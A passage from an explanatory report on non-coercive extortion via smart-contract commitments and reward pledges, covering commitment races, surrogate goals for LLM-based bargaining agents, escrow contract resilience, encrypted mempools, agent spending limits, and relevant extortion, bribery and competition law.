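The result doesn't extend to three players. In another of their examples, Row and a third player, Mat, have identical payoffs. If Mat commits first, Column can get her preferred outcome, which leaves Row and Mat with 1 each. If Row commits first and Mat last, Row can successfully threaten Column, and he and Mat get 2 each. Non-coercive extortion often involves three parties (the target, the payee and an outsider), so a target can't assume that committing early is best.

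It also matters whether a commitment can refer to other commitments or only to actions. In another example, Mat gets 2 if Row plays Bottom, but Column wants Row to play Top. Column can discourage Row from playing Bottom by threatening to respond with Right, which would give Row 0. Mat can't overcome this threat with a commitment that depends only on the others' actions. If Mat rewards Row for playing Top, Row plays Top anyway, and if Mat doesn't, Column's threat deters Row from playing Bottom.

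But Mat succeeds by committing to reward Row for playing Top only if Column has made the threat. Column would get at most 1 if she did, so she does better not to make it. Row then plays Bottom, which gives Row and Column 3 each and Mat 2.

A target or a friendly third party could use such a commitment to punish anyone who makes an extortionate pledge. But an extortioner could also commit to threatening everyone who adopts a refusal policy. Ramírez and colleagues point out that games with such commitments can have a "folk theorem", meaning that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. They suggest this may be a sign of opportunities for extortion.

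### The commitment race

In Concord, Row does best if he binds himself to refuse before the outsider binds itself to the pledge, and the outsider does best if it goes first. Both therefore have a reason to hurry. This is the commitment race problem, and its main danger is that each side binds itself before it knows what the other has done. Harrenstein and colleagues show how badly this can turn out:

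| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitments, the players choose Top and Left. Row can raise his payoff from 1 to 2 by committing to Bottom, because Column would then play Right. Column can protect her payoff of 3 by committing to Left. If each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, they play Bottom and Left and both get nothing.

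Conditional commitments can contradict each other. Suppose Row commits to answering Left with Top and Right with Bottom, while Column commits to answering Top with Right and Bottom with Left. Whatever they play, one player breaks a commitment. Harrenstein and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the players commit in a fixed order, but they don't explain where the order comes from.

Row's one advantage in this race is that he can adopt a general refusal policy before he knows anything about the game, while the outsider needs to know the payoffs to choose a pledge. But the outsider can also act early by releasing a program that threatens every exposed player it finds, without checking for refusal policies. With a demand of 2 and a pledge of 3, such a program makes money as long as fewer than 40% of targets refuse. Until refusals reach that level, each target with a refusal policy ends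 up with 6 instead of 8, and other people get most of the benefit of discouraging the program.

To avoid the worst outcome, Row can limit his policy to threats made after he published it. If the outsider committed first, Row pays and keeps 8. This limit requires a reliable record of dates, which a blockchain provides, but the limit also rewards extortioners for committing earlier.

### Concealing or misreporting payoffs

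An extortioner has to know what the target stands to lose. Suppose the outsider in Concord thinks Row might lose either 4 or nothing from the shift in play. The outsider can demand at most 4 and must pledge at least 2, so no threat is profitable if it thinks the chance of a loss of 4 is one in three or less.

Row might also lie about its payoffs. Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, studied games in which a leader commits to a strategy based on the payoffs a follower reports, and the follower can misreport them. In their first example, the follower gets 3 by reporting truthfully and 4 by lying. They showed that if the leader can't commit to acting at random, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does.

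Non-coercive extortion fits this result if the extortioner is the leader, the target is the follower and the payee's response is predictable. An outsider can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by staying silent, so silence meets the condition, and a target can avoid the threat if the outsider believes its lies. Row could claim, for instance, that he gets 10 from Bottom and Left and so would lose nothing by refusing.

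This defence works against threats of harm too. When the threat is a promised reward, the extortioner can also be misled about the payee's payoffs. If it thought that Column would lose only 1 by playing Left, it might pledge her 1.5, and she would still play Right.

However, the lie works only if it is believed. Chen and colleagues assume that the leader doesn't realise what the follower is doing, which they think plausible when, for example, an online shop deals with huge numbers of customers at once. An extortioner who learns from behaviour will believe Row's claim only if Row acts on it. If the extortioner makes the threat anyway, Row has to refuse and accept 6, just as he would with a refusal policy. Claiming false payoffs could also lose Row useful contracts, because people who want to pay him to cooperate need to know what would persuade him.

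### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are meant to reduce the damage when a threat fails, whereas the defences so far try to stop the extortioner from profiting. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) traces the idea to a 2017 proposal by Tobias Baumann. An agent that cares about preventing some real harm also adopts the goal of preventing something harmless, and responds to threats against either goal in the same way. A threatener can then use the harmless threat and expect the same result. If the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the harmless threat, nobody suffers the real harm.

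Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer called safe Pareto improvements in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who act through computer programs. It defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to those programs that leaves every player at least as well off whatever the original programs were, so nobody has to predict how the original programs would have played.

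The idea also works for promised rewards, at least on paper. In Concord, the real threat is to pay Column 3 for playing Left. A harmless substitute would be to give her some money whatever she did, because she would then still play Right. If Row refuses, the payoffs are:

| What the outsider pledges | Row | Column | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 to Column if she plays Left** | 6 | 11 | −3 |
| **1 to Column whatever she does** | 10 | 11 | −1 |
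| **3 to Column whatever she does** | 10 | 13 | −3 |

If Row pays the fee, all three pledges lead to the same result. If he refuses, either substitute leaves him with 10 instead of 6 and makes nobody worse off.

The outsider will accept the substitute only if Row pays in exactly the cases where he would have paid under the real threat. This is difficult because a gift to Column doesn't hurt Row, so he would rather refuse. If the outsider expects him to refuse, it will go back to the real threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* therefore stresses that a surrogate goal has to be credible. A smart contract might help by making Row lose a deposit if he treats the two threats differently, but someone would have to know how he would have answered the real one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) discusses safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that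 others can verify afterwards.

The cheaper substitute also encourages more threats. An outsider who risks only 1 breaks even if a third of targets pay, compared with 60% when it risks 3, so Row may lose more in fees than he saves in damage. The gift of 3 avoids this because a refusal costs the outsider as much as before, but it also gives the outsider no reason to prefer the substitute. Row should also ignore harmless threats from anyone who couldn't make the real one, because paying them would create new extortioners.

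Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal doesn't hurt the extortioner, who therefore has less reason to ignore it or rush to commit first. But it leaves the fee unchanged, so it is more useful to a target who would otherwise have threats carried out against it than to one who always pays.

### Telling extortion from an ordinary offer

An agent has to recognise extortion to refuse it, and may not be able to do so from the contract alone. Ramírez and colleagues give two readings of the outsider's offer in their production game. In one, a government tells carmakers to pay a tax or else accept a subsidy for making fewer petrol cars. In the other, a dominant firm demands a fee from a smaller competitor and, if refused, will pay that competitor to produce less. The payoffs to the producer and the buyers are the same in both.

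One possible test is whether the party making the offer would still make it if it knew the target would refuse. A government that wants fewer petrol cars might well pay the subsidy anyway. The outsider in Concord would drop the offer, because it would lose 3 by going ahead. This test identifies the cases where a refusal policy helps, but not every case where an offer does harm. Column passes it in the production game because she gains from paying Row to play Top, but her offer still leaves him 4 worse off.

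To apply the test, Row must know the outsider's payoffs, and an extortioner will claim that it would pay Column in any case. Row can find out by refusing, but that leaves him worse off if the claim is true. He might learn more from how the outsider has treated other targets, if he can be sure it is the same outsider.

A target can lose by refusing too many contracts or too few. In Jackson and Wilkie's contribution game, players who refused all contracts would get 0 each instead of 2. A target could instead refuse only contracts where the payment buys nothing except the cancellation of someone else's reward. That would allow people to pay each other for cooperating, but it would also rule out some ordinary business. For example, a shop that buys exclusive rights from a supplier is partly paying the supplier not to serve its rivals. An extortioner could also get around the policy by selling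 Row a worthless service and making its pledge against anyone who hadn't bought it.

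## What designers, platforms and lawmakers can do

A target has to deal with threats one at a time, but the designers of a market or blockchain can try to remove something that all such threats need, such as a contract's ability to check what the payee did or the payee's ability to keep the reward. Lawmakers can punish the demand itself. Each of these remedies also hinders some contracts that people have good reason to sign.

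### Games that commitments cannot change

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) defines a game as *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when its players can bind themselves beforehand. Let G be a game with n players and P an ordered list of k different players. Let C(P, G) be the game in which the players in P choose their commitments in that order and everyone then plays G. G is k-resilient if, for every possible list P, each subgame perfect equilibrium of G has a counterpart in C(P, G) with the same payoffs for everyone, and vice versa. It is fully resilient if it is n-resilient. The condition must hold for every order because a designer can't control who deploys a contract first.

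A game that withstands k commitments also withstands fewer, but it may not withstand more. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, Player 1 chooses left or right. After left, Player 3 picks outcome A or B. After right, Player 2 picks C or D. They rank the outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| **Player 1** | D, C, A, B |
| **Player 2** | C, A, D, B |
| **Player 3** | C, B, A, D |

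Player 2 would pick C, so Player 1 goes right and the result is C. No single commitment changes this. But if Player 1 commits first and Player 2 second, Player 1 can commit to going left unless Player 2 commits to picking D. Left would lead to B, which Player 2 likes least, so Player 2 complies and Player 1 gets D. A designer who tested only one contract at a time would have judged this game safe.

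Designers can quickly check a game for this kind of extortion if it has two players who can see every earlier move. The method works up from the ends of the game tree, listing the outcomes that the first player to commit can bring about. That player can force an outcome on the other by threatening a reachable one that the other likes less. Running the method once for each order of commitment completes the check. Landis and Schwartzbach show that checking larger games can be as hard as solving a game with contracts, but designers can often keep a game small enough to check.

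#### Two escrow contracts

Landis and Schwartzbach compared two published smart contracts that hold a buyer's money until a seller delivers. Suppose an item is priced at 10 and is worth 16 to the buyer and 6 to the seller.

The first contract, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, is for digital goods. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the item and puts down a deposit, say 4. The buyer pays in the price plus a deposit of 4. The seller then submits either the right item or a wrong one, and the buyer accepts or disputes it. If the buyer disputes, the contract compares the item with the fingerprint, and whoever was in the wrong loses their deposit. The payoffs are:

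| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Right item, accepted** | 6 | 4 |
| **Right item, disputed** | 2 | 4 |
| **Wrong item, accepted** | −10 | 10 |
| **Wrong item, disputed** | 0 | −4 |

Without commitments, the buyer accepts the right item and disputes a wrong one, so the seller sends the right item. But a seller who commits first can threaten to send a wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right item. The buyer gets 0 by refusing and 2 by complying, so he complies and loses his deposit.

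The seller gains nothing from this, since she gets 4 either way. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that indifferent players prefer to hurt the others. A seller who cared only about money would need another motive, such as a fee of up to 4 from the buyer for dropping the threat. In this simplified version, a deposit above 6 would make the buyer refuse. In the full version, the seller can also submit garbage, and according to Landis and Schwartzbach the attack then works with a deposit of any size.

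The second contract, by Schwartzbach, uses an outside arbitrator. The buyer pays the price into the contract, and the seller sends the item outside the blockchain. To dispute delivery, the buyer adds a deposit, 10 in this example. The seller can either give up, in which case the buyer gets everything back, or match the deposit and let the arbitrator decide. The winner receives the price and gets their own deposit back.

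Suppose the arbitrator is wrong 5% of the time. A buyer who disputes a genuine delivery ends up with −3 on average. If the seller threatens to send nothing and fight any dispute, the buyer can expect −1 by refusing to cooperate, so he refuses. Even if the buyer complied, the seller would average 3 instead of 4. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this contract is fully resilient, but it needs an arbitrator who is right more often than not, and somebody might bribe the arbitrator.

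#### What resilience leaves out

Concord passes this test because, as Landis and Schwartzbach note, a game is automatically resilient if all its players have the same favourite outcome and that outcome is the equilibrium. Yet Concord is also Ramírez and colleagues' main example of a game that an outsider can exploit. This is possible because the definition of resilience covers only players who restrict their own actions, while an outsider's reward changes the players' payoffs.

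The first escrow contract fails the resilience test, but it is more expensive than the second for an outsider to attack. Suppose an outsider demands a fee from the buyer and pledges to pay the seller for not delivering if the buyer refuses. The buyer stands to lose 6 under either contract. Under the second, a seller who doesn't deliver gives up and ends with 0 instead of 4, so the outsider must pledge more than 4. Under the first, she also loses her deposit, so the outsider must pledge more than 8.

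The usual test in research on transaction fees is also narrow. It checks whether a miner and some users could gain together from a private payment. Ethereum's fee mechanism passes when blocks are large, as Landis and Schwartzbach point out, but the test doesn't cover users who make binding commitments against the miner. A designer worried about extortion should add the extortioner to the model as a player whose moves include a demand and a pledge, then solve the larger game. For a two-by-two table, it is enough to calculate the two bounds on the pledge and the target's loss.

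### Hiding what the contract has to check

Ramírez and colleagues' scheme works only if the extortioner can anticipate the game and the contract can determine what the payee did. Hiding a move for a few seconds interferes only with the first condition.

In a commit-reveal scheme, players publish a sealed version of their move and open it later. They can't change a sealed move, so if Column seals her choice of Right before the outsider pledges a reward for Left, the pledge comes too late to influence her. The scheme offers no such protection if the outsider publishes the pledge before she seals her move, because the contract can wait until she opens it and pay her then.

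#### Encrypted transaction queues

Encrypted mempools apply this idea to pending transactions, hiding them until the blockchain has fixed their order. They are mainly meant to stop sandwich attacks and similar forms of MEV. They would also stop an extortioner from spotting a trade in the queue and threatening the trader, but the extortioner could still find regular arrangements in the blockchain's history.

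*EIP-8184* (Elowsson, Florentine and Ma, 2026) is a draft design for such a queue on Ethereum, called LUCID. The sender encrypts a transaction and attaches a readable ticket that pays its fees. The builder commits to including the transaction without knowing its contents. Then the sender or a chosen key publisher releases the key, a committee of validators votes on whether it arrived in time, and the transaction runs at the start of the next block. Encrypted transactions can take up at most an eighth of a block's capacity. The draft doesn't prescribe an encryption method because no known method meets all the requirements at Ethereum's scale, including a credible path to withstanding quantum computers.

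LUCID also creates a new action that someone could reward, because a sender who holds the key can withhold it and stop the transaction from running. The ticket's fees are due either way, so the sender loses only the transaction. Everyone can see that the transaction never ran, so a contract could easily check this and pay the sender.

In *h is for hardness*, some developers opposed making LUCID the main feature of Hegotá, a planned Ethereum upgrade. They objected that few encrypted mempools operate at scale, and that all the ones they know of leak information such as the transaction's gas limit. They wanted another 6 to 12 months of discussion and prototypes. Ethereum's page on *Hegotá* doesn't list LUCID among the changes scheduled or under consideration. It gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected time for the upgrade, but planning is at its earliest stage and no date is confirmed.

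The evidence for other designs comes largely from simulations and prototypes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of MEV, describes BlindPerm, which combines encryption with a random transaction order. In a simulation on historical data, BlindPerm reduced profits from arbitrage and sandwich attacks. The drawbacks the survey lists include key management, delays and the risk that nobody decrypts the transactions in time.

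Secrecy can also help an attacker. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) studies perpetual futures, which have no expiry date and require regular payments between the two sides, based on how far the contract's price differs from the market price. If a hidden order distorts the contract's price, other traders can't react until the order is revealed, which may be after the payment. Whether encryption helps or hurts therefore depends on whether an attacker would gain more from this delay or from seeing other people's orders.

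Decryption keys are another weak point. Often a committee holds shares of a key, and any large enough group of members can decrypt early and sell what they see. According to *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026), the damage depends on how long the key lasts, because a leaked key exposes every later round that uses it. Using a fresh key for each round limits the exposure to one round. If early access is worth $1,000 a round, leaking a key that lasts 100 rounds could be worth $100,000, so any deposit meant to deter the sale has to be correspondingly larger. The paper warns against basing deposits on attackers' past profits, since those don't show the most that a leak could earn. Replacing the committee with two specialised roles simplifies coordination, but *Themis Consensus Extension v1* (2026) notes that the system then depends more on the honesty of whoever fills them.

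#### Votes that nobody can prove

Blocking the reward itself requires keeping the payee's action secret permanently, as in a secret ballot. Online systems such as Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, a voting system for Ethereum, imitate this by letting voters replace their voting key in secret. An operator collects encrypted ballots, ignores any signed with an old key, and publishes the total with a proof that the count is correct. A voter can show a briber a ballot, but the briber can't tell whether it counted. However, the operator can still read the votes and could sell evidence of how people voted.

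A briber can still pay based on the result, but that gives each voter in a large electorate very little reason to change their vote. But when there is only one payee, the result often reveals what they did. For example, anyone who sees that Row got 6 in Concord knows that Column played Left.

Some systems can't keep votes secret without giving up a function they need. SchellingCoin was designed to pay people for voting with the majority, so a visible payment would reveal how they voted. Ethereum counts validators' signed votes in public and rewards validators based on them.

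Trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor, can undo the secrecy of a ballot. It runs a program its owner can't alter, and can prove to others which program it is running. A voter who wants to sell a vote can use the hardware to create the voting key and run a program that signs only the votes the briber has paid for. The voter never learns the key, so can't secretly replace it, and the hardware gives the briber the proof of the vote that the voting system was meant to prevent. A voting system could require evidence that voters know their own keys, but this would inconvenience people who keep keys in secure devices to protect them from theft.

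Secrecy that defeats an extortioner's pledge also prevents contracts from rewarding cooperation, because payments can't depend on hidden actions. Varian's compensation mechanism would fail too.

### Making rewards harder to earn or keep

Letting players refuse rewards changes little on its own. In Concord, Column gains by accepting the reward, so she has no reason to refuse. Platforms could instead fine the action that the extortioner rewards, or take a share of the reward.

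Let m be the larger of the two lower bounds on the pledge, which is 2 in Concord. If the payee has to pay a fine f for the named action and a tax takes a share τ of the reward, the pledge must satisfy

c₂ > (m + f)/(1 − τ).

A fine of 4 for playing Left raises the smallest pledge in Concord from 2 to 6. For an outsider who demands 2, the break-even acceptance rate rises from 50% to 75%. But the fine doesn't reduce the amount Row would pay, because he still loses 4 if Column switches. The fine therefore only makes an outsider who is confident of success lock up more money.

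In the version of Concord where Row would receive the reward, a fine doesn't lower the maximum fee either. The fine makes Top less attractive to him, but the outsider has to raise the pledge by the same amount to make him play it. The two changes cancel out, so the outsider can still demand any fee below 4.

Fines also penalize people who have done nothing wrong. If Ethereum's validators lost their whole reward, instead of about a quarter of it, for voting for the losing block in a short split, the smallest bribe that could buy their votes would nearly quadruple. But so would the losses of honest validators who voted for the wrong block because of a slow connection.

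A tax on rewards does even more damage to useful contracts. In Jackson and Wilkie's contribution game, each player needs to receive 2 for contributing and will pay at most 3, so any tax above one third ends the cooperation. The same tax would only force the outsider in Concord to pledge slightly more than 3. A successful extortioner owes no tax because it never pays the reward, whereas people who pay each other to cooperate owe it every time.

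Even a very high tax may not be enough to prevent extortion. Landis and Schwartzbach proved that in the popsicle game, where a tax takes a share of whatever the seller extracts, commitments can change the outcome at any tax rate below 100%.

Contracts can also compensate people for penalties. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) describes a client who hires two servers for the same computation and uses a contract to set them against each other, so that neither wants to collude. The servers can respond with their own contract, in which one server, the ringleader, puts in a deposit and a bribe, and the other puts in an equal deposit. The second server collects the bribe if both report the agreed wrong answer, and a server that backs out loses its deposit. With suitable amounts, cheating becomes the most profitable choice again. The client could raise the original penalties, but the servers could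 then raise their deposits.

A blockchain could try to keep such contracts out. Sarenche and colleagues point out that the attacker's commitment device may be running on the protocol under attack. But validators would have to recognise the contract, and Ethereum is moving towards giving builders less power to exclude transactions. The main change in Hegotá, called FOCIL, lets a committee of validators list transactions that a builder has to include. This makes it harder to pay one builder to leave out a victim's transaction, but it would also help an extortioner get a contract onto the blockchain.

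### Limits on what agents may sign

An agent's owner can limit how much it may spend without approval. If Row's agent can pay at most 0.5, an outsider who pledges slightly more than 2 needs at least 80% of targets to accept. As with a refusal policy, the outsider has to see the limit beforehand. The limit also has to apply to total spending, or the outsider will ask for several small payments.

Ethereum accounts can already enforce such limits with additional infrastructure. The Hegotá upgrade should make this simpler through frame transactions, which let an account apply its own rules, such as a spending limit or a requirement for several approvals. Developers have scheduled this change but haven't yet released it on the main network.

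Similar controls exist outside blockchains. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets users sign a mandate that sets out what an agent may buy and on what terms. The mandate proves what the user authorised, but it can't show whether a fee bought anything except the cancellation of a threat. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems for linking agents to the people responsible for them, shaping how agents deal with each other, and detecting and repairing harm. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test these systems. It counts commitment devices among the useful parts of the infrastructure, so the same systems could help an extortioner make a pledge binding and help investigators identify who made it.

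Restricting the payee's agent would be more effective, because the threat works only if someone takes the reward. But Column's owner gains when Column takes the reward, so the owner has no reason to restrict her. A platform would have to require the restriction, for example by letting agents act only on rewards from approved contracts. That would also block new kinds of contracts until someone had reviewed them.

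Human approval is slow, so an extortioner can set a deadline too short for a person to meet. The person may also decide to pay, since paying 2 to avoid losing 4 is sensible in a single case. Each owner sees only one offer, but a reviewer who works for the platform can see when fifty agents receive the same demand on the same day and warn them all.

The reviewer can be corrupted too. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, model a supervisor who reports on a contractor and can make secret deals with them. Either side can threaten to send a report that hurts the other unless the other agrees to the deal. If the contractor has more bargaining power, as is likely when contractors choose their own supervisors, hiring the supervisor is worth nothing to the client, because the supervisor approves whatever the contractor wants.

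Mookherjee and Tsumagari cite two reforms that stopped organizations from choosing their own auditors. In an experiment in India in 2009–10, some firms got randomly assigned pollution auditors instead of appointing their own. The auditors reported more pollution, and independent checks found that actual pollution fell. Italy began randomly assigning auditors to municipal budgets in 2011. Property tax collections, budget surpluses and debt repayments rose, especially in places with a higher risk of corruption. These results concern human auditors and ordinary corruption, but they are much firmer evidence than anything available for agent controls. They suggest that the platform, rather than the agent's operator, should choose who audits an agent.

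*Cross Chain Bribery Contracts* (2023) describes bribers on blockchains as extremely hard to trace. Identity checks would make threats easier to trace, but they would exclude people who use permissionless blockchains so that they don't have to identify themselves. An extortioner could also avoid the checks by paying the reward somewhere that doesn't require them.

### What the law covers

Legal definitions of extortion often cover more than threats of violence or exposure. In England and Wales, section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause someone a loss. In *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* (1937), Lord Wright said that menaces include threats of any action that is detrimental or unpleasant to the person addressed. Under the Act, the person making the demand need not be the one who would carry out the threatened action.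 The outsider's demand in Concord therefore fits the wording of the offence quite well, even though Column would do the harm.

Under a wide exception, a demand isn't unwarranted if the person making it believes that they have reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. In *Thorne*, a trade association offered to take money from dealers who broke its pricing rules instead of putting them on a stop list. The House of Lords held that this could be lawful if the association was promoting its legitimate business interests. A dominant firm that charged a competitor for not subsidising a rival might make the same argument, though an outsider with no stake in the game would find that much harder.

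US federal law helps the target less. The Hobbs Act defines extortion as obtaining property with the owner's consent through the wrongful use of force, violence or fear, and courts accept fear of economic loss. But in *Levitt v. Yelp* (2014), a federal appeals court rejected an extortion claim by businesses that alleged the review site had manipulated their ratings to make them buy advertising. The court required them to show either that they had a prior right to be free of the threatened harm or that Yelp had no right to seek payment for what it offered. Row has no right to make Column play Right, so he would have to argue that the outsider had no right to charge for silence. That argument is stronger here than it was against Yelp, which sold advertising, but the case doesn't settle whether it would succeed.

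Bribery law mostly protects people from disloyalty. The UK's Bribery Act 2010 covers payments for improperly performing a function that carries an expectation of good faith, impartiality or trust. New York's commercial bribery law covers payments to an employee, agent or fiduciary without the employer's or principal's consent. Column plays for herself, so she betrays nobody by taking the money, but a manager who was paid to vote with customers' coins might be betraying those customers. If a software agent passes the reward on to its owner, the owner usually has no loss to complain about.

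Under the Delaware decision *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), buying shareholders' votes isn't automatically illegal either, unless the aim is to defraud or disenfranchise the other shareholders. But a court might not treat token holders in a DAO like shareholders.

Competition law comes closer to regulating the reward itself. In 2009, the European Commission found that Intel had paid computer makers to delay, cancel or restrict products that used a rival's chips. The EU's General Court upheld that finding in 2022, although it annulled the part of the decision about Intel's rebates. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that a drug company's large payment to keep a competitor off the market can violate antitrust law. Companies had made the payments in both cases, but in successful extortion the reward is never paid, so investigators would have to build a case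 from the demand and the fee. The EU rule also applies only to dominant firms, so it would not cover most outsiders who make offers through smart contracts.

Rules on market manipulation differ in how much they depend on deceit. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the US Supreme Court associated manipulation in securities law with practices meant to mislead investors. An extortioner's pledge is public and true, so it misleads nobody. The EU's regulation on crypto-assets (MiCA) prohibits behaviour that secures an abnormal or artificial price without a legitimate reason. A pledge that moved a token's price might therefore break the European rule without breaking the American one.

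To close these gaps, lawmakers could ban either the reward or the fee. A ban on rewards that harm someone else would also cover exclusive supply deals and subsidies. A ban on demanding money in return for not paying a third party would be narrower, but it would still need exceptions for genuine settlements. It would also not cover rewards promised to the target, as in the second version of Concord, unless the wording included them.

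A target who has already paid could sue to recover the money. English law allows this if the extortioner obtained the money through illegitimate pressure, but in *Pakistan International Airline v Times Travel* (2021) the UK Supreme Court kept the rule narrow where the threatened act is lawful. The target would also have to find the extortioner. A court can order a known company to cancel an offer or return a fee, but it can't make a smart contract release money in a way its code doesn't allow. Civil claims are therefore most useful against identifiable firms with assets.
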